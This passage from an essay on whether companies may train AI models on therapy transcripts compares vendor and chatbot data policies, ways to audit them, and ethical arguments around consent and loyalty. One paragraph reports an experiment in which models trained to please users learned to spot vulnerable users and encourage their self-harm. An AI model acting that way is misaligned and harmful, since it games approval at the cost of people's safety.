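Blueprint, another note-taking company, makes broader public promises. On its trust page, it tells therapists "Your data is your practice, not our product" and criticizes companies that anonymize data and claim ownership of it. Its business associate agreement allows it to use de-identified information for internal purposes such as analytics and product development. Its privacy policy adds another purpose, improving the "models used as part of the Services".

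A therapist who read only the trust page would probably not expect that permission. The documents do not strictly contradict each other, because Blueprint can leave ownership with the therapist and still use a de-identified copy. The permission also does not prove that Blueprint has trained anything. If Blueprint does not intend to train on sessions, it could remove the doubt by deleting the word "models" and adding a prohibition to the contract, since a signed agreement is harder to change than a public denial.

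Other vendors write notes without keeping a permanent transcript. Sessions Health masks identifying information before sending text to its AI supplier and destroys the transcript when the therapist signs the note, or within seven days. Owl Practice's *Why we built smart notes around trust not training data* describes seven days as a judgment about how long busy clinicians need to finish their notes. Therapists who don't need that long can delete the transcript at once. A vendor can also promise not to train on conversations but still store transcripts, as Berries does (Michigan Public, 2026).

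Upheal takes a third position, saying in *What happens to your clients words?* that it trains on nothing until both the therapist and the client have agreed. The page is marketing, and it gives no evidence for its claim that many competitors train on de-identified sessions by default. But requiring consent from both is a better standard than SimplePractice's default, because the client has to agree before the company uses their words.

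### Objections from therapists and unions

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who cofounded the Psychotherapy Action Network, called Talkspace's collection of data "awful" and said it takes advantage of people at a vulnerable time. She objects to the existence of a full transcript as well as to its later use. In 2019 she and others wrote to the American Psychological Association about Talkspace's practices, including what they considered inadequate privacy protection. Talkspace sued them for libel within weeks. A court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether the criticisms were fair.

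In 2026 her organization warned therapists about SimplePractice's new default. Its brief cited the risk of re-identification and argued that corporations tend to see confidential disclosures as "a monetizable asset". Even perfect de-identification would not resolve the second concern, because a therapist could still object to a company profiting from what a client said in confidence.

Unions are more worried about jobs. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider and insurer, went on strike on March 18, 2026, after the company refused to prohibit AI tools from replacing them. Unions representing therapists also supported the Illinois law on AI therapy and a similar proposal in California. Using sessions as training data raises concerns about both jobs and privacy, because a counseling model learns mainly from what the therapist said. A therapist whose sessions are used this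 way helps build a model that might compete with her, usually without being paid. SimplePractice offers no compensation for transcripts and says it has no intention of building an AI therapist.

Some Kaiser staff object to recording visits even when the company keeps little of the data. Adriana Webb, a social worker in Los Angeles, told The Markup (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026) that many of her patients with conditions such as HIV do not want the diagnosis in their chart. Kaiser replied that clinicians must get consent before they use the recording tool, Abridge, and that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days. A short retention period limits later misuse but does little for patients who speak less freely when recorded.

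### Ash and "expert data"

ClearHealthCosts reports that some clinicians fear companies will use their sessions to create AI therapists, and cites Ash as a reason to take the fear seriously. Ash is a mental health chatbot made by the start-up Slingshot AI. Its advertising describes a "large-scale dataset of proprietary expert data" and contrasts this with tools built from internet text.

"Expert data" could mean recordings of real therapy, dialogues written by professionals (like those behind Therabot), or clinicians' ratings of a model's answers. "Proprietary" means only that Slingshot controls the data. Readers of the advertisement can't tell whether any client's session was used to train the model or what that client agreed to. The advertisement does show that companies see expert material as a selling point, which gives anyone who holds therapy transcripts a reason to think they are worth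 money. Slingshot could answer these questions by publishing the kinds of data it used, the number of real clients involved and the consent form they signed.

### General chatbots and a companion app

Many people describe the same problems to a general chatbot, and by default the company can usually train on what they type. The large developers let users opt out, but each has exceptions.

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" or uses a temporary chat. Turning the setting off affects new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, which could be a long discussion of the user's marriage.

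In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions and connected health records, and said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. Someone asking whether to tell her husband about an affair might not think of it as a health question, and so might ask it in an ordinary chat, where that commitment does not apply.

Anthropic did not generally train on personal Claude conversations until it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It then asked users whether to allow training, with the switch set to allow it by default. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years, compared with 30 days after deletion if the user refuses. The new terms cover new chats and old ones that a user resumes, so if someone returns to last year's conversation about her depression, the earlier messages can also be used for training.

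Turning the setting off stops Anthropic from using her later chats. It does not remove earlier chats from models already trained or training runs already under way. Anthropic can also use conversations she sends as feedback. If its systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use the text to improve its detection of misuse, including by training models to do so. People in crisis could be more likely to trigger such a review because they write about suicide or violence.

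Google is more open about using human reviewers. By default, its Gemini app saves an adult's chats for 18 months and uses them to improve Google's services, and reviewers read some of them. Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. It disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and can keep them for up to three years, so deleting a conversation does not remove the reviewed copy. If a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google holds new chats for up to 72 hours to run and protect the service, again with an exception for feedback.

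Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which users have set up to act as therapists. BBC News reported in January 2024 that people had exchanged 78 million messages with one called Psychologist, more than half the number Talkspace later counted in its whole collection. Character.AI's privacy policy lists training its models as one use of personal information. In August 2024, the company licensed its language models to Google. Google could benefit from what the models had learned from users even if the deal included no chat logs.

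The same developers generally give business customers better terms. SimplePractice's contract bars Anthropic from training on a client's therapy transcript. But if the client later describes the same session to Claude from a personal account, Anthropic may train on that conversation unless she has opted out in her settings.

| Service and date of terms | What it keeps | Does it train a model? | Default | How to refuse | Data already used |
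|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkspace therapy, July 2025 | Full transcript, in the medical record | Yes, Talkspace built Tee on its therapy data | Use allowed | No separate US setting; request deletion | Policy does not address trained models |
| Tee, May 2026 | Conversations with the chatbot | Terms allow product development | Use allowed | Request deletion | Policy does not address trained models |
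| SimplePractice, June 2026 | De-identified transcript | No, according to the company | On for new users of the tool, off for earlier ones | Therapist changes the setting | Stays in the pool; no deletion |
| Sessions Health, undated | No transcript after the note is signed, or after 7 days | No, according to the company | Deletion | Not needed | None kept |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts, early 2026 | Chats, until the user deletes them | Yes | On | Change the setting or use a temporary chat | Opting out covers new chats |
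| Claude, personal accounts, August 2025 | Up to five years if training is on | Yes | On | Change the setting or use an incognito chat | Stays in finished models and current training runs |
| Gemini, personal accounts, September 2025 | 18 months; reviewed chats up to three years | Yes | On | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | Reviewed copies survive deletion |

### What an outsider can check

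Anyone can read a company's terms and compare dated copies to see what changed, and a therapist can check which settings are on in an account. These checks show only what the company has permission to do.

Talkspace's statements to investors can be better evidence of what it has done than its privacy policy. The policy refers to new products in general terms, while Cohen told shareholders that the company had trained a model on its data. Executives can face legal trouble for misleading investors about something important, but they also have a reason to exaggerate a dataset's size and value. The claim that Talkspace trained on therapy records therefore deserves more confidence than the 450 million figure.

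Blueprint has an independent auditor examine its security controls each year, and Talkspace commissions annual security assessments. These reviews can find weak passwords or employees with too much access. They would not normally establish whether an engineer with proper access had used transcripts to train a model, unless the company asked the auditor to check.

Deletion is hard to verify from outside the company. A client can later request a copy of her data to see whether it still includes the old messages, but their absence would not rule out backups or a de-identified copy. SimplePractice says it cannot find her transcript, so she could not meaningfully make such a request there.

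A former Talkspace client could try to test Tee by subscribing and entering the beginnings of messages she had saved. If the chatbot completed several unusual ones word for word, she would have strong evidence that it had trained on them, but she would learn little if it did not. The more sensitive membership tests usually need the probabilities that a model gives to each word, which a chat window does not display. Talkspace could give an independent expert access to those probabilities and a list of the records it used to train Tee.

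SimplePractice's denial is harder to test because outsiders have no suspect model to query. An auditor would need logs showing who opened the transcripts and which programs processed them. SimplePractice says it already keeps audit logs of access, so it could let an outside auditor inspect them and publish the findings. It could also hire researchers to try to re-identify a sample of its transcripts on its own servers, which would test its boldest claim without exposing any client.

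## Ethical arguments for and against

A developer could comply with HIPAA, publish honest terms of service and still wrong the clients whose sessions it trains on. Not training on the sessions could also do harm, if the resulting model would have helped people who can't get care.

### People who have no therapist

Laurie Patton, who once ran a college in rural Vermont, has seen how hard it is to staff mental health services there. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), she writes that AI tools can help where underfunded services fall short, though they cannot entirely replace human connection. Patton does not discuss training data. But according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), which opposes replacing therapists with language models, an effective AI therapist may have to learn from real therapy conversations. If so, keeping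 every transcript out of training would leave people without a therapist with less effective AI tools. On similar grounds, danah boyd defended Crisis Text Line's internal use of its conversations.

Bedor Hiland (2022), in *How Smart Tech Tried to Solve the Mental Health Crisis*, replies that mental health technology often gives poorer people an inferior substitute for care and so deepens the inequality it was meant to reduce. This is a good reason to demand evidence that a chatbot works, but a weaker reason to withhold an effective one from someone who would otherwise get no care. A developer who cites people without care as a justification should at least offer them the product at a price they can afford.

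Even if training on counseling sessions has a large benefit, one client's sessions among many thousands change a model very little, so the developer loses almost nothing by letting her refuse. The benefit is therefore a much better reason to ask many clients for permission than to use everyone's sessions without asking.

### People who already confide in chatbots

Many people will tell chatbots about their problems regardless of what ethicists decide. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* reports that commercial therapy bots used by millions of people gave dangerous answers. A model that learned from skilled therapists when to challenge a client or ask about suicide might do less harm.

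But some of the danger comes from what developers reward. The same paper describes an experiment that trained models to please users, some of whom responded favorably to encouragement of self-harm. The models learned to recognize those users and encourage them to harm themselves. Adding real transcripts would not fix that reward. Experts can also write dialogues for the most dangerous situations, as Therabot's team did.

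People may share more private information with a more convincing chatbot. Anvari and Wehbe (2025) warn in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* that users may reveal more than their problem requires because they trust the system too much or because its design encourages them to. If the company also trains on those conversations, the privacy problem grows as the product becomes more successful.

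### The precedent of medical research

Researchers have long studied health records without asking each patient, under safeguards like those of CRIS, the London psychiatric database. Patients often accept this. UC San Diego reports that 67.1 percent of respondents in one survey would share every item in their records with researchers at their own health care institution. Health Data Management's *Why patients are picky about what health data they’re willing to share* reports that only 3.7 percent of the 1,246 participants would refuse that institution altogether, but that the figure rose to 28.3 percent for some outside parties.

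Patients also care about being asked. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2019), 82.2 percent of cancer patients thought doctors should ask at least once before researchers use de-identified records. The share fell to 68.7 percent after a discussion and was 73.1 percent at follow-up. The researcher Reshma Jagsi said many of them intended to agree but wanted "the respect of being told and having the chance to say no".

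The precedent is strongest for a university that keeps the records and the model under its own control. It is weaker for a product open to the public, because a medical study usually publishes averages, while a model can retain passages from the records. Both surveys also concerned medical records in general, and a therapy transcript can be far more revealing than a list of diagnoses and prescriptions.

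### Clients missing from the data

Letting clients refuse could make a model worse for the kinds of people who refuse most often. *Patient Comfort With Audio or Video Recording of Their Psychotherapy Sessions* (Briggie, Hilsenroth and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 390 people at a university clinic. Those who were more paranoid, or more sensitive in their dealings with others, were less comfortable with recording, so a dataset of volunteers would probably contain too few of them. Clinicians can add to the gap. One clinician in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* chose not to use an AI note-taker with patients who had delusions about listening devices.

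Using these clients' sessions without permission would be a poor remedy. Someone who fears that people are secretly listening would be badly hurt to learn that a company had kept her sessions. Developers could instead recruit more widely, use acted sessions, or warn that they have not shown the model to be safe for certain users. Briggie and colleagues also found that comfort with recording varied with the clinician who did the intake interview. A clearer explanation might therefore persuade more people, but it may also be that some clinicians press harder than others.

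### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, a view she calls contextual integrity. Applying it requires identifying the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it moves.

Suppose a therapist tells a clinical supervisor about a client's affair. The supervisor also owes the client confidentiality and is helping with her treatment. If a software company trains a chatbot on the session in which she disclosed the affair, the information goes to a business that uses it to build a product. Removing her name lowers the risk of exposure but doesn't change who receives the information or why.

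The evidence on what clients expect is thin but mostly supports Nissenbaum's emphasis on the recipient. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites research in which patients were willing to share anonymized data for research but worried about it reaching insurers or technology companies. According to *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), clients would reasonably expect closed models governed by an institution, though its interviews were with therapists, not clients. Keeping a transcript can go against patients' expectations even before anyone trains on it, because, as *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* points out, patients are unlikely to expect a human clinician to remember every word forever.

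One objection is that norms can be mistaken or out of date. Recording therapy was once unusual, but 2011 guidelines for England's public talking-therapy program told trainees to tape every session, according to *Recording therapy sessions* (Brown, Moller and Ramsey-Wade, 2013). Under Nissenbaum's theory, a practice that breaks an existing norm can be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Developers could plausibly argue that a model that helps therapists learn serves the purposes of therapy, but they could hardly argue this for customer service software. They would still have to show that the practice doesn't damage therapy, for instance by making clients less open.

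Another possible objection is that training transfers no information about a client if nobody can learn anything about her from the model. Strong differential privacy for each client would nearly meet that condition, but most products don't guarantee it. Even with that guarantee, the developer would still have received her transcript.

### Loyalty to the client

A therapist is supposed to act in the client's interest, and a vulnerable client has to rely on the therapist's judgment. Suppose a note-taking company offers therapists $20 off each month if they leave the model-training setting on. A therapist who accepts has a reason to describe the setting favorably, or not to mention it. The client can't easily tell whether the therapist's advice about recording is for the client's good or the therapist's.

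The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy similarly argues that recording sessions for clinical supervision is ethical, given informed consent, because it is very likely to benefit the client. That justification would usually not extend to training a language model on the sessions, because the model would be built for other people.

Supervision may also fail to benefit the client. Brown and colleagues surveyed five clients and about 25 therapists, who said recording benefited the therapist and named no benefits for clients. Therapy has always depended on some clients letting trainees learn from them, and a duty of loyalty that forbade every use of a client's sessions without a benefit to that client would forbid much of this as well.

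A more plausible duty would let a client help others but bar the therapist from putting other interests ahead of the client's. The therapist could tell the client about a donation program, but should not accept a payment or discount for her agreement and should not learn her answer. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data. Such a duty would matter most for platforms and chatbots, where the company rather than a therapist decides how to use the conversation.

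### Who gains from the disclosures

The privacy group EPIC accepted academic research on Crisis Text Line's scrubbed conversations but objected that the Loris arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments.

Bedor Hiland argues that people often use a free or cheap service because they have no other source of help, so a company cannot claim to widen access to care and also tell anyone who dislikes its terms to go elsewhere. A psychologist who analyzed users' data for a mental health app under its terms of service told her that the work "starts to feel like a clinical trial with no consent process".

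Defenders can reply that profit often pays for care. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, so the company's success would have supported the helpline. Drug companies profit from what they learn in clinical trials, and few people think this makes the trials wrong. Academics also benefit from research through grants and career advancement. On this view, the problem is an unfair division of the gains. According to the 2024 paper on digital mental health that Eysenbach cites, researchers should produce socially valuable knowledge and share the benefits and burdens of research fairly. A platform might give clients free access to the chatbot their sessions helped train, or spend part of the revenue on therapy for people who can't pay.

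This reply refutes the claim that profit is always wrong. But a share of the gains can't replace permission, because a client who would have refused may not want the money or the chatbot. Profit also gives a company a continuing reason to find new uses for the conversations it holds, so a commercial developer needs stricter limits on later use than a university project that ends when its funding runs out.

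### Whether clients would say less

In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court reasoned that patients who fear exposure will hold back. If training on their sessions also makes clients hold back, it could harm even those whose sessions never leak, and the transcripts would become less useful.

Promises of confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to confide in doctors and seek care. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear different recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5 percent were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39 percent when the doctor did not mention it. The share willing to seek care in the future rose from 53 to 67 percent. Students were also more willing to return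 after an unconditional promise (72 percent) than after one with exceptions (62 percent). The experiment measured students' intentions rather than actual visits.

Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy. Of these, 39 percent had never told their clinician about suicidal thoughts, most commonly because they doubted it would stay confidential. They may have feared a call to their parents, which is very different from fearing that their words would end up in a dataset.

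The closest evidence on reuse itself comes from an old survey. For the California HealthCare Foundation's *Consumers and Health Information Technology* (2010), pollsters asked 1,849 US adults to imagine that their doctor's record system could share their health information without their name, birth date, address or Social Security number. Fifteen percent said they would withhold something from the doctor, 50 percent said they would not, and 33 percent were unsure. People may not do what they predict, and the question was about doctors in general. Still, these respondents were reacting to de-identified data, so removing names would not reassure everyone.

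Studies of recording are more encouraging. In *Manifest Reactions of Patients and Interviewers to the Use of Sound Recording*, an early study of 35 psychiatric patients, 60 percent showed no visible disturbance when told about the recording, and another 20 percent were visibly disturbed only at first. Briggie and colleagues found that 71 percent of their 390 patients would consider recording, and that discomfort with it was not significantly related to refusing treatment, leaving early or doing worse. The five clients in Brown and colleagues' survey said they soon forgot the recording device, although 25 others who were invited did not respond.

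Clients can appear relaxed about being recorded without being candid. Brown and colleagues cite a 1965 study of eight clients who spoke more favorably about themselves when they knew they were being recorded than when researchers taped them secretly. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, and no ethics board would now approve the method, but the study is one of the few to compare what clients actually said.

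Warnings about privacy sometimes have no measurable effect. Herbert, Marschin and colleagues (2021), in *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, gave 227 German students an online survey that included questions about mental health. Reminders about privacy risks, promises of safe storage, or both together did not change how much they disclosed. *Experimental studies of disclosure risk, disclosure harm, topic sensitivity, and survey participation* likewise reports a series of experiments in which realistic information about the risk of exposure did not affect people's stated willingness to join a survey. But answering a researcher's questions once is much less personal than a year of therapy.

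AI may add a separate discomfort. In an experiment with about 1,180 people, reported in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, disclosure was highest with a human doctor, lower with a doctor assisted by AI, and lowest with AI alone. The drop for the AI-assisted doctor was especially large in psychiatry. A physician in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recalled a patient who refused an AI note-taker for a sensitive problem even after the physician promised to delete the recording. But a clinician in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* had expected patients with eating disorders to hold back and found that the tool was no barrier.

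No published study appears to have measured what therapy clients say after learning that a company will train on their sessions. Existing evidence suggests that most clients would change little and a minority would withhold something. This could matter a great deal if they withheld abuse or a plan for suicide. A clinic could test this by telling half its clients about an optional data donation program before treatment and the other half afterward, then comparing when each group first raised sensitive subjects.

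A company can't defend training on counseling conversations by saying that clients still speak freely, if they do so because they don't know about the training. A practice that is harmless only while clients are unaware of it depends on keeping them uninformed. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, only two of eight clinicians said they had asked permission to record the people playing their patients. One of the simulated patients said that a real patient would ask, "Where is this information going?"

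### Three invented cases

| | University trial | Therapy platform | Crisis line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help trainee therapists practice | Build a subscription chatbot | Help an outside company build a counseling chatbot |
| Consent | Signed after treatment ends | Accepted terms of service | A link to terms, sent during the crisis |
| Profit | None | Goes to the company | A license fee pays for more counselors |
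| Access | Transcripts and model stay at the university | Anyone can subscribe to the model | The company receives a copy of the chats |
| Relationship | Former clients of the university's clinic | Current and former therapy clients | Strangers who wrote once, in distress |

The university trial is ethical if an independent board approves it and the researchers remove details about other people. Clients know the purpose, can refuse without affecting their care, and face little risk from outsiders. Real projects already have some of these features. For *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026), researchers in Germany analyzed 106 sessions from 88 patients on their institution's own machines, with an ethics committee's approval. They told patients about the research use before therapy began, which is earlier than ideal.

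The university's use of the conversations could become unethical if it changed who had access to the model. If it later licensed the model to a chatbot company, the clients' original consent would not cover the new use, and the university would have to get their consent again or train a new model without the conversations of those who refused. Profit alone would not make the use unethical. A company could also run the trial ethically under the same terms and independent review.

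The platform's plan is wrong because its clients have not meaningfully agreed to it. Better de-identification would reduce the danger but would not fix the lack of consent. The company could make the plan acceptable by asking each client separately after treatment, using only the sessions of those who said yes, and testing the chatbot for memorized text before selling it. The platform could also reasonably use messages without a separate opt-in to improve a suicide-risk alert like Talkspace's, which protects its own clients, as long as it tells clients plainly that it does so.

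The crisis line is the hardest case. The purpose of licensing its chats is close to what the texters came for, the fee would help people like them, and asking their permission could reveal to someone who shares their phone that they had contacted the line. But they wrote when they had little ability to weigh terms and perhaps no other source of help, and the line would lose control of the chats once it licensed them. It should refuse even if it never promised to keep the chats from companies, and such a promise would strengthen the case against licensing.

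As a compromise, the company could bring its chatbot to the crisis line, whose staff would test it on old chats inside a closed system. The testing would be under independent review, and the chatbot would not be trained on the chats. The company would receive scores and descriptions of the chatbot's mistakes, but none of the texters' words. To collect training data, the line could ask new texters for permission a few days after the crisis, if they had agreed to a follow-up message. It could also use old chats to teach its own volunteers.
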